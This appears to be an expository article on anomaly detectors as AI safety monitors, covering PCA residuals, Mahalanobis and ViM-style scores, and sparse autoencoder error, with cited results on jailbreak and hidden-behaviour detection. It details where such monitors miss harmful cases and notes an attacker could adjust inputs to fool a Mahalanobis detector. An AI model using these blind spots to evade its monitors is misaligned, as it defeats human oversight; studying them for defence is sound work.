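# Unexplained residuals as safety signals: sparse autoencoder error, probe uncertainty, perplexity and surprise

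## What a residual is and why it might signal danger

Anomaly detection means modelling ordinary cases and flagging those that do not fit. AI safety researchers apply it to neural networks and their input text, hoping that attacks, hidden behaviours and malfunctions will stand out. The residual is the part of a case that the model of ordinary cases does not account for, and a case with a large residual is flagged.

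Safety monitors that look quite different share this design. Some measure the error a sparse autoencoder makes when it rebuilds a network's internal state from a few learned directions. Others measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model. Still others measure the uncertainty of a probe, a small classifier that reads one concept from a network's internals.

A neural network processes its input in layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called the activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The activation has about 4,096 numbers in some of the language models studied in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026). The trusted data are the examples that a monitor's builder accepts as normal, and the reference model is a simpler model fitted to them. The reference model can be as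 simple as the average of the trusted activations, in which case the residual of a new activation is what remains after subtracting that average. A better reference model explains more of the ordinary variation, so it leaves smaller residuals on ordinary cases. The anomaly score summarizes the residual as a single number, which is larger when the case fits the reference model worse.

The word "residual" has another meaning in transformers, the usual design for language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding (the vector that represents a token on entry) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from this running total and adds its own result to it. The residual stream is not a residual in the statistical sense of something unexplained or left over. The two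 are easy to confuse because many monitors take their activations from the residual stream and then compute a residual of them.

### The procedure

Building an alarm of this kind takes four steps:

1. Collect trusted data.
2. Fit a reference model to them.
3. Score each new case by what the reference model misses.
4. Flag the cases whose score exceeds a threshold.

The threshold usually comes from the trusted data too. A builder who accepts false alarms on 1% of normal cases sets it at the value that 99% of trusted cases stay below.

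Chemical engineers worked this way long before there were language models to monitor. A plant has hundreds of sensors, and *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) shows why monitoring them with separate upper and lower limits fails. In its example, two measures of product quality normally move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. A customer complains about a lot that is well within the limits on both measures. Plotting the two values against each other reveals a combination that the process never produces when it runs well.

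Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard tool for modelling such relationships. It keeps the directions along which the trusted data vary most and discards the rest. If it keeps two directions, the reference model is a plane through the data. A new observation can then be unusual because it lies on the plane but far from most of the trusted data, or because it lies off the plane.

Hotelling's T-squared, which takes its name from the statistician Harold Hotelling, measures the distance along the plane. If tᵢ is the observation's coordinate along the i-th retained direction and sᵢ² is the variance of the trusted data in that direction, then

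T² = t₁²/s₁² + t₂²/s₂² + … ,

summed over the retained directions only. The Q statistic, also called the squared prediction error, covers the rest. If x is the observation and x̂ is its reconstruction from the retained directions,

Q = ‖x − x̂‖² ,

the squared perpendicular distance from the plane. Jackson and Mudholkar, in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis* (1979), worked out how to test whether the residual of a single observation is too large to be chance, on the assumption that the true covariances of the data are known.

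MacGregor and Kourti argue against combining every direction into a single T-squared number because the discarded directions mostly contain noise and have tiny variances. T-squared divides by those variances, so a trivial fluctuation would trigger an alarm.

### A worked example

Suppose the trusted data have two coordinates, both centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The reference model keeps the first axis and drops the second. There are three new points, the last of which is harmful.

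| Point | Position | T-squared | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (30, 0) | 30²/10² = 9 | 0 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0 | 4² = 16 |
| C (harmful) | (5, 0.5) | 5²/10² = 0.25 | 0.5² = 0.25 |

If the trusted data follow a bell curve on each axis, 99% of them have a T-squared below about 6.6. The same limit applies to Q here only because the spread across the axis is 1. Point A exceeds the limit for T-squared but not for Q, while point B exceeds only the limit for Q. Plain distance from the centre would not have flagged B, which is only 4 units out, closer than about seven in ten trusted points.

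Strictly speaking, only Q measures a residual. The retained axis reconstructs A perfectly, so A has no residual. But the reference model also includes the fact that trusted points seldom lie 30 units out along that axis, so A is unexplained in a looser sense.

Point C easily passes both tests because its position is ordinary. The two coordinates do not record whatever makes it harmful, so any threshold that flags it would also flag most of the trusted data.

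A recent simulation shows the split between T-squared and Q. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a chemical plant that language models help to run, with a PCA monitor to detect faults. They fitted the monitor to 3,040 samples of normal operation, each with 42 measurements and controller outputs, and kept 23 components, which explained 95.6% of the variance. The limits were 67.9 for T-squared and 5.07 for Q, and three consecutive samples over either limit confirmed a fault. When they made a pressure sensor give false readings from minute 15, the monitor confirmed the fault within a minute, mainly through Q, because the sensor's readings were inconsistent with those from the other instruments. The larger rise in T-squared came only at around minute 47, after the plant's controllers had been responding to the false readings for half an hour.

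Neither statistic is better in every case, which is a reason to run both. Much of the testing in this field uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant with 52 variables and about twenty scripted faults. *Explainability* (2021), a work on deep learning for fault detection, reports that PCA with 15 components detects an average of 61.77% of faulty samples in this process using T-squared and 74.72% using Q. The two statistics remain the industry yardstick. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026), for example, benchmarks a new method against them.

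### How to grade an alarm

The false positive rate is the share of normal cases that the alarm flags, and recall is the share of bad cases that it flags. Lowering the alarm's threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores above a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, normal cases tend to score higher than bad ones.

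AUROC can overstate how good a monitor is. It averages performance over all thresholds, including many that would be unacceptable in practice, so a monitor can have a respectable AUROC but poor recall at the low false positive rates that a working system needs.

### The appeal

Residuals are attractive as a safety signal because, unlike most ways of monitoring activations, they don't require examples of the danger in advance. *GAVEL* (2026), a proposal for rule-based monitoring, describes the prevailing approach as running datasets of misuse through a model and training a classifier on the resulting activations. It warns that a classifier trained on hate speech may flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. Chen and colleagues point out that new jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model comply with requests it was trained to refuse) and new kinds of harm keep appearing after the training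 set is fixed.

A monitor fitted only to normal data avoids this problem, at least in theory. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that may have a hidden behaviour, training a second model to reproduce the first model's activations on harmless prompts. Because those prompts never trigger the hidden behaviour, the second model can't learn it from them. The difference between the two models' activations should then be close to zero on harmless prompts and large when the first model is doing something else.

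Chen and colleagues measured how well detectors work without unsafe examples. They fitted several reference models to the activations of six language models, using about 206,000 safe examples for each, and tested them on requests for harmful content, toxic language and adversarial attacks. One of their detectors scores an activation by the residual that a locally adjusted sparse autoencoder leaves. On LLaMA3 8B it reached an AUROC of 0.912, against 0.972 for a probe trained on labelled unsafe examples. The gap was wider when the threshold was set to flag 5% of normal cases: the residual caught 45% of the unsafe ones and the probe caught about 90%. Labelled examples therefore help a great deal on familiar harms, but a fair comparison would use harms that the probe had never seen, where its advantage might shrink or vanish.

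### Where the inference can fail

The four steps measure only how badly a case fits the reference model. Treating a bad fit as a sign of danger requires inferring that the unexplained case is unusual, and that the unusual case is dangerous. This inference can fail because the reference model is poor, the unusual case is harmless, or a dangerous case looks normal.

A large residual may reflect the reference model more than the case. MacGregor and Kourti call the choice of reference data critical, and tell engineers to leave out any period containing the kind of event they want to detect later. In the worked example, if the engineers had collected their data only on calm days, when the spread across the axis was 0.5 instead of 1, the 99% limit on Q would have fallen to about 1.7, and roughly one normal case in five would have exceeded it in regular operation. If they had instead pooled several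 ways of running the plant and got a spread of 3, the limit would have risen to about 60, and point B, with its Q of 16, would not have been flagged.

*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) argues that pooling is the usual practice and that it leaves engineers with "an extreme-event detector rather than a sensitive fault monitor". Contaminated data also cause problems. When *Quantum Annealing for Robust Principal Component Analysis* (2025) added outliers to the Tennessee Eastman data, an outlier-resistant variant of PCA beat ordinary PCA only at false positive rates above 20%, which few operators would accept.

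Even with good data, results depend heavily on the form of the model. Chen and colleagues fitted two models to the same safe examples, using activations from Qwen3 8B. A Gaussian mixture got an AUROC of 0.942, while Deep SVDD, a neural network trained to map normal cases into a small sphere, got 0.389. Someone who had tried only Deep SVDD might have concluded that activations hold no usable signal.

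Even when the reference model is good and a case really is unusual, the case may be harmless. Plants change their throughput on purpose, and people bring new subjects to chatbots every day. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of harmless text that their trusted data lacked, everyday sentence completions and ordinary helpful conversations. One of their better detectors, which scores an activation by its distance from the nearest cluster of safe examples, had AUROCs between 0.762 and 0.937 on the original test. When the normal cases included the new text, its AUROCs fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models the AUROC was below 0.5, which means a harmful case was more likely than not to score as less suspicious than a harmless one.

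Adjusting the score separately for each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, brought the AUROC above 0.96 on every model. However, this remedy requires labelled examples of harm, and the score was originally attractive because it didn't need them.

Even if every alarm were justified, a case without an alarm could still be unsafe, because of point C. Three faults in Tennessee Eastman are examples. Faults 3 and 9 disturb the temperature of one of the feeds, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) repeats the usual explanation that these faults escape detection because they produce no observable change in the mean or variance of the measurements. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) reports results that fit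 this explanation. Kernel PCA, a version of PCA for curved relationships, caught more than 98% of the samples with faults 1 and 2, whether by T-squared or by Q. For fault 9 it caught 3.9% by T-squared and 2.6% by Q, while flagging 3.75% of the normal samples in the same test, so it did about as well as an alarm that went off at random.

Researchers commonly drop these three faults from the benchmark, as both *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* and *Explainability* do. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since no method can find what the sensors do not record. But the published averages then overstate how well the methods would work for a plant operator, who still has to deal with faults such as the sticking valve.

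## Measuring distance and leftover directions in a network's features

The plant engineer's monitor carries over to a neural network almost unchanged, with activations in place of sensor readings. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, where it is easy to find out-of-distribution (OOD) test cases, which come from a different source than the trusted data. For example, they can give images of house numbers to a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles.

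The activation just before an image classifier's final step is called the feature vector. The final step multiplies this vector by one set of weights per class, which gives each class a score called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The simplest alarm flags an image when its highest probability is low. But a classifier can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data, so researchers also score the feature vector itself.

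### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from a trusted mean, scaled by how much the trusted data vary in each direction. (T-squared is the square of the same distance, measured along the retained directions only.) Researchers have since applied it to many other networks, including language models with planted behaviours. The basic detector works like this:

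1. Run the training images through the network and record the feature vector f(x) of each.
2. Average the feature vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from every feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from the differences, pooled over all classes.
4. For a new image, compute the squared distance to each class mean, d_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).
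5. Use the smallest of these distances as the anomaly score.

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ does the scaling, as dividing by the variances does in T-squared. If the trusted data don't vary at all in some directions, Σ has no inverse. According to *Igeood* (2022), this happens often, and the usual remedy is a substitute called the pseudo-inverse. It gives those directions a weight of zero, so the detector ignores any departure along them, even though such departures are arguably the most suspicious.

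Lee and colleagues justify the method by noting that if the features of every class followed a bell curve with the same covariance, the class probabilities would take exactly the softmax form. This is only suggestive, since features that don't follow bell curves can also produce softmax probabilities. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the original classifier, which is better evidence that the means and covariance describe the features well.

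One test measured how well two alarms on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, could detect images of house numbers. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal images, an alarm based on the highest probability caught 32.5% of the house numbers and the basic Mahalanobis detector caught 54.5%. Two additions raised the Mahalanobis detector's rate to 96.4%. One changes each image slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, which separates normal and unfamiliar images further. The other combines scores from several layers in a weighted sum.

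Lee and colleagues tuned these additions on 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they then tested on. When they tuned them on artificially perturbed normal images instead, recall on the house numbers fell to 75.8%. The drop was larger for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Its recall fell from 91.9% to 41.9% on house numbers and from 90.9% to 56.6% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. Even the lower figures beat the highest-probability alarm, but the best results depended on having examples of the OOD images the detector was supposed to find.

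*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that in many networks, feature vectors vary in length far more than the bell-curve assumption allows, both within and between classes. The score then depends largely on length, so long vectors look anomalous and short ones look normal, whether or not the image is familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often pass as normal because they produce weak activations and hence short vectors.

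Once identified, this nuisance variation was easy to remove by dividing every feature vector by its length before doing anything else. They measured the detector's miss rate, which is the share of OOD images that get past a threshold set to accept 95% of normal ones. Image researchers call this "FPR95" because they count normal images as the positives. Across 44 networks trained to recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all but three networks benefited. On a network called SwinV2-B, the original detector failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, and the corrected one failed none.

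### Scoring what the main directions leave over

The classifier's final step discards information. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 numbers in its feature vector but only 1,000 logits when it classifies ImageNet. The feature vector can therefore change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. An alarm based only on the logits or probabilities can't detect such changes.

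*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) recovers some of this information with a residual like the Q statistic. It first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the final step is a multiplication with no bias term. It then keeps the D main directions of the training data, much as PCA does, and scores a new feature vector by ‖r‖, the length of the part r that lies outside those directions.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines this residual with the classifier's own confidence by treating ‖r‖ as the logit of an invented extra class, "none of the above". Since residuals and logits come in different sizes, it first multiplies ‖r‖ by a constant α, the average highest logit on the training data divided by the average residual length. The anomaly score is the softmax probability of the invented class. Ranking images by that probability gives the same order as ranking them by

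α‖r‖ − ln(e^l₁ + e^l₂ + … + e^l_C),

where l₁ to l_C are the ordinary logits. The logarithm is a measure of confidence known as the energy score. An image therefore looks more anomalous if its residual is long or its logits are low.

Wang and colleagues tested this on BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The AUROCs below are for Texture (close-ups of surfaces), iNaturalist (photographs of plant and animal species), and the average across four OOD datasets.

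| Score | Texture | iNaturalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 |
| Residual alone | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

The residual works excellently on textures but is mediocre on species. Wang and colleagues explain that telling an unfamiliar species from a familiar one depends on fine differences between classes, and the residual ignores which class an image resembles. The species photographs also had the shortest residuals of the four datasets, averaging 4.65 against 8.16 for textures. ViM outperformed both of its components, but two methods that use the classifier's outputs still beat it on iNaturalist. On ViT, a transformer with broader training, ViM and Mahalanobis scored almost the same, at 0.962 and 0.960.

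### CORE: the direction of the leftover

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) note in *CORE* that such methods may perform best on one network and fail on another. They attribute this to mixing two signals, the classifier's confidence and whether the image resembles real members of the predicted class. Their method, CORE (confidence and residual), tries to separate the two.

If z is the feature vector and w is the weight vector of the predicted class, CORE splits z into

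z∥ = (zᵀw / ‖w‖²) w and z⊥ = z − z∥.

The part z∥ lies along w and fully determines the logit of the predicted class, so the leftover z⊥ has no effect on it. Yang and colleagues found that the leftovers of genuine members of a class tend to point the same way. They therefore average the leftovers of some trusted images from each class to get its typical direction. A new image's membership score is the cosine of the angle between its leftover and the typical direction for its predicted class. CORE standardizes this score and the energy score using their means and standard deviations on trusted data, then adds them and treats images with a low sum as unfamiliar.

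Suppose the weight vector for "cat" is (1, 0, 0) and the leftovers of real cats typically point along (0, 1, 0). Two images have feature vectors (5, 3, 0.3) and (5, 0.3, 3). Both get a "cat" logit of 5, and their leftovers are equally long. The cosine between the leftover and the typical direction is 0.995 for the first image and 0.10 for the second, so only the leftover's direction distinguishes the second image from a typical cat.

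CORE's leftover covers all but one dimension of the feature vector, including most of the directions in which trusted data vary, so it is not a residual in the same sense as ViM's. In CORE, the unexplained part is how much a leftover differs from the typical leftover for its class.

Yang and colleagues compared CORE with 16 other methods on five networks, using eight OOD datasets for each. Three were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, and two were transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them to one another. The table gives average AUROCs for some of the methods. KNN measures the distance to nearby trusted examples, ComboOOD adds such a distance to Mahalanobis, and ASH sets small activations to zero before recomputing the logits.

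| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT (transformer), ImageNet | Swin (transformer), ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Leftover direction alone | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.882 | 0.813 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.849 |
| Mahalanobis, normalized | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
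| ViM | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.896 | 0.816 |
| KNN | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 | 0.727 |
| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 | 0.805 |
| ASH | 0.808 | 0.774 | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 | 0.664 |

CORE has the best average and no very poor result, though ComboOOD is clearly better on CIFAR-100. CORE's average miss rate is less impressive. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, CORE let through 59.2% of the OOD images, slightly more than ComboOOD's 58.7%.

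The leftover is more informative in transformers. The average cosine was higher for normal images than for OOD ones in every network, but the difference was only 0.048 to 0.086 in the convolutional networks, compared with 0.267 in ViT and 0.325 in Swin. Other methods do badly on transformers. ASH is the clearest example, because its performance collapses on transformers even when the networks are all tested on the same ImageNet data. ASH relies on most activations being near zero, which is common in convolutional networks but not in transformers.

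KNN's fall from 0.815 on ResNet-18 to 0.448 on ViT is harder to interpret because the dataset and the amount of trusted data change along with the network. KNN had the whole CIFAR-100 training set for ResNet-18, but about 13 images per class for ViT. When Yang and colleagues gave KNN the whole ImageNet training set, it scored 0.778 on ViT and 0.795 on ResNet-50. Most of the apparent gap between architectures therefore came from a shortage of trusted data, although the same shortage lowered KNN's score much less on ResNet-50.

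Yang and colleagues argue that CORE is robust because z∥ and z⊥ are at right angles, so its two scores should fail on different images. But perpendicular vectors can still yield correlated scores, and the energy score also uses the weights of all the other classes, which overlap with z⊥. On normal images, the correlation between the scores ranged from 0.06 on Swin to 0.49 on WideResNet. Combining them helped most on WideResNet, so independence can't be the whole explanation.

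### Trusted data, layers and directions

A builder must first choose the trusted data, which limits the choice of method. Mahalanobis and CORE need a class label for every trusted image, while ViM needs only the images and the network. A language model has no short list of classes, so a builder has to use a single mean or create groups, as Chen and colleagues did by clustering their safe examples.

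The amount of trusted data matters more for some methods than for others. In Yang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, using 1% of the training set instead of all of it lowered CORE's AUROC by at most 0.008, because an average direction takes few examples to estimate. It lowered ComboOOD's AUROC by 0.125 on ViT. More data did not always help. KNN on Swin scored 0.836 with 1% of the data, 0.714 with 10% and 0.859 with all of it. Wang and colleagues warn that a detector's score will be too high if builders tune it on the same normal images they use to grade it, so they should set some trusted data aside.

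Choosing a layer is harder. Lee and colleagues found that early layers, which respond to simple visual patterns, often separated unfamiliar images better than the last layer. Yet when Wang and colleagues added lower layers to the Mahalanobis detector on BiT, its average AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.56. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023), a study of medical images, concludes that different kinds of unfamiliar pattern are easiest to detect at different depths. It recommends running several detectors at different depths, each with its own threshold, rather than relying on the last layer or a weighted combination.

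Weights are a problem because setting them requires OOD examples. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses only the second-to-last layer for this reason. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show that the weights depend on the examples. Early layers got the most weight for some tissue slides, middle layers for surgical video and late layers for ImageNet. Two OOD datasets for ImageNet also led to different weights. Lee and colleagues' weighted detector averaged 0.984 on their three medical tasks but only 0.544 on ImageNet.

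PRISM, a detector by Krumpl and colleagues, uses no weights. It averages each selected layer's activations over the image, scales each average to length 1 and joins them into one vector. It then applies PCA, keeps 512 directions, and multiplies the squared Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the residual outside them. With these settings fixed, PRISM averaged 0.939 over ten tasks with natural, medical and industrial images, against 0.891 for the normalized Mahalanobis detector.

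Because PRISM multiplies the distance by the residual, a low value of one can mask a high value of the other. In the earlier worked example, points A and B would both score zero, since each is unusual on one measure and perfectly ordinary on the other. With hundreds of dimensions, neither factor is likely to be near zero, but a very low value can still have this effect. On the medical tasks, PRISM's residual alone did better than the product (0.957 against 0.949). On ImageNet, the residual alone scored only 0.764 and the distance alone scored 0.899.

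The number of directions to keep matters less by comparison. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 when the feature vector had more than 1,500 numbers and 512 otherwise, and they suggest keeping between a third and two-thirds of the total for networks with fewer features than classes. *In or Out?* (2023), which re-examines ImageNet tests, follows a similar rule but keeps half the directions when the vector has fewer than 768 numbers. When Krumpl and colleagues varied the number of directions from 128 to 768, PRISM's average AUROC stayed between 0.930 and 0.935.

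### The "wrong questions" objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better formulas can't fix this approach. A distance in feature space measures whether an image produces unusual features, but the builder wants to know whether the image came from a different source. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and those features need not show where an image came from.

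In their simplest demonstration, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy was then shown dogs. The features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks also fit dogs, so cats and dogs were almost in the same place in feature space. The Mahalanobis detector got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both normal and OOD features from four ImageNet networks to find out how much of the failure came from the features and how much from the distance. Even with access to OOD features, which no real detector has, the classifier couldn't fully separate the harder datasets. On ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of classes absent from ImageNet, its AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect, even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong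 because a curved boundary might separate what a linear one can't. However, the detectors that people use did worse than the linear classifier.

They also chose directions for the Mahalanobis detector by running PCA on normal and OOD features together and keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number worked best. AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average, but the directions that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. This is compatible with PRISM's insensitivity to the number of directions. PRISM takes its directions from normal data alone, and changing how many it keeps doesn't identify which ones will matter.

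In a further experiment with ResNet-50 features, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. As they did so, the model fit normal images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD images better. Lee and colleagues had found in one of their tests that Mahalanobis distance worked better than Euclidean distance. The best distance evidently depends on which unfamiliar inputs the detector receives, and its builder doesn't know that in advance.

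Adding the classifier's confidence, as ViM and CORE do, helps only when confidence and distance fail on different images. In Li and colleagues' tests, ViM did not consistently beat its simpler rivals. Confidence also causes false alarms. A photograph of several objects is normal for ImageNet, but the network spreads its probability over several labels. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, confidence-based scores had AUROCs of only about 0.6.

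Still, these detectors often work. Even Li and colleagues grant that benchmark results are sometimes reasonable, and some are much better. PRISM reached 0.9998 on a brain-scan task without any OOD examples for tuning, and Müller and Hein's corrected detector cut the miss rate to 17.7% on its best network. Unfamiliar images often produce unusual features, and when they do, it makes no practical difference that the detector measures how unusual the features are rather than whether the image is unfamiliar. Not every change of source warrants an alarm, either. A detector should not flag photographs from a new camera if they produce ordinary features and correct labels.

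This reply refutes the claim that the whole enterprise is misconceived, but it doesn't help with the dogs, which the network labels confidently and wrongly. It also relies on benchmarks that differ greatly in difficulty. Wang and colleagues warn that a method can easily do well on a dataset with a narrow theme, such as Texture, if it happens to suit that theme. On ResNet-50, CORE's AUROC was 0.954 for textures but 0.676 for SSB-Hard, whose classes were chosen to resemble those in ImageNet. At the usual threshold, CORE failed to flag 86.7% of the SSB-Hard images.

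Good average results are even weaker evidence of how a detector will handle deliberate attacks. Lee and colleagues detected images altered to fool a classifier, with an AUROC of 0.958 against one of the stronger attacks, but those attacks were not designed to fool the detector as well. An attacker who knows the detector might fool it by copying their tuning step, which adjusts an image slightly to reduce its Mahalanobis distance.

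## What sparse autoencoder error is made of

PCA describes every activation with the same fixed set of directions. This seems too rigid for language models, which appear to represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions, with only a few present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a reference model that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The part it fails to rebuild is its error. Whether this error can serve as an alarm depends on what it contains when nothing is wrong.

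### From activation to error

The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, which holds one strength for every feature. Most of the strengths are zero. The decoder then adds up the feature directions in proportion to their strengths:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The function σ makes the list sparse. In a TopK SAE, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, it keeps each value that exceeds its feature's own threshold. The number of active features is called L0.

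Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimize, over many tokens of text,

‖x − x̂‖² + sparsity penalty.

For JumpReLU, the penalty is proportional to L0, the number of active features. TopK needs no penalty because k already fixes that number. Older designs penalize the sum of the feature strengths, which tends to make the strengths too low.

The error vector is e = x − x̂, and the error norm ‖e‖ is its length. The squared norm has the same formula as the Q statistic. Researchers usually judge an SAE by its fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the total variance of the activations.

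Suppose a, b and c are orthogonal unit vectors and an activation equals 5a + 3b + 2c. An SAE that has learned a and b but not c might reconstruct it as 4.5a + 3b. The error is then 0.5a + 2c, with a squared norm of 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. The missing feature c contributes 4 of this, and the underestimated strength of a contributes 0.25. PCA avoids the second kind of error because it computes the coordinate along each retained direction exactly.

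A large error can have mundane causes. The text may contain a concept too rare to be in the dictionary, or the encoder may have estimated the feature strengths incorrectly. The activation may also contain structure that no sparse sum of directions can capture. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, lists the assumptions behind sparse dictionaries: each feature is a single direction, lies within a single layer, and is rarely active. Anything that breaks these assumptions is likely to end up in the error, even when the input is ordinary.

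Not every missing concept can stay in the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out which concepts an ideal dictionary can leave there, assuming the older penalty on the sum of feature strengths. A concept can stay in the error if it varies widely while each learned feature is off. But if "labrador" occurs only when "dog" does, a dictionary with a "dog" feature has to include some of the labrador direction in that feature. The contents of the error therefore depend on which concepts occurred together in the SAE's training text. If that text included a harmful special case of a familiar concept, that case might leave little error for the same reason.

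### A good score can hide a large error

The fraction of variance unexplained can make an SAE look much better than it is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction. The cause is a handful of enormous values, called massive activations, in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. An SAE gets most of its score by reconstructing this direction almost perfectly.

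Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained fraction outside it is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained fraction of the total. For Qwen, that factor is roughly 890.

The raw error norm is mostly unaffected by this problem, since less than 0.3% of the total error lay along the dominant direction. But if a score divides the error by the size of the activation, a token with a massive activation would look well explained whatever else was happening at that token. Dropping the first token of each text solves the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where the dominant direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen the share is still 99.7%. Delisle and Tan instead remove the dominant direction before training the SAE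 and add it back to the output. This cut the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

### Most of the error norm is predictable

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of an SAE's error can be predicted from the activation it reconstructs. They used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and two public collections of SAEs, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, through the models. Because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct, they used only tokens after position 200. This left about 247,000 activations. They used 150,000 to fit the predictions and the rest to test them.

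They first looked for a vector a whose dot product with x predicts the squared error norm. In most settings this linear prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared norm. It did worse in the first and last few layers, and for sparser and wider SAEs.

A linear formula can predict the squared length of the error if the error consists of missing features. Suppose an SAE lacks two features, c and d, which are at right angles to each other and to everything it has learned. Whenever they are present, c has strength 2 and d has strength 3. Let a = 2c + 3d. On a token with only c, a·x is 2 × 2 = 4, and on a token with both, it is 4 + 9 = 13. In each case, this equals the squared error. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is only approximate.

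On Gemma 2 9B, simpler predictors of the error norm did much worse than the full activation. Engels and colleagues tried token identity, the number of active features, activation length and the language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. Only token identity ever beat the full activation, and only in the first few layers. The error norm is therefore not a simple stand-in for the model's loss. Nor is it just a measure of vector length, which was the problem Müller and Hein found with the Mahalanobis distance.

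Predicting the whole error vector e is a harder test. Engels and colleagues fitted a matrix B so that Bx approximates e. This explained 15% to 72% of the variance in e, with lower figures for wider and less sparse SAEs. The cosine similarity between Bx and x was about 0.5, which suggests that B does more than correct for reconstructions that are too short, as Gemma Scope's are by about 10%. If that were all B did, the cosine would be close to 1.

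Larger SAEs also failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error on that token well. The predictions got worse as the difference in size grew, but they remained good overall.

This is a problem for using the error norm as an alarm. All of these measurements come from ordinary text, where most of the variation in the norm is a stable property of the context, so an alarm with a fixed threshold would keep flagging the same kinds of harmless passage. A larger SAE would lower the scores but would not much change which tokens score highest.

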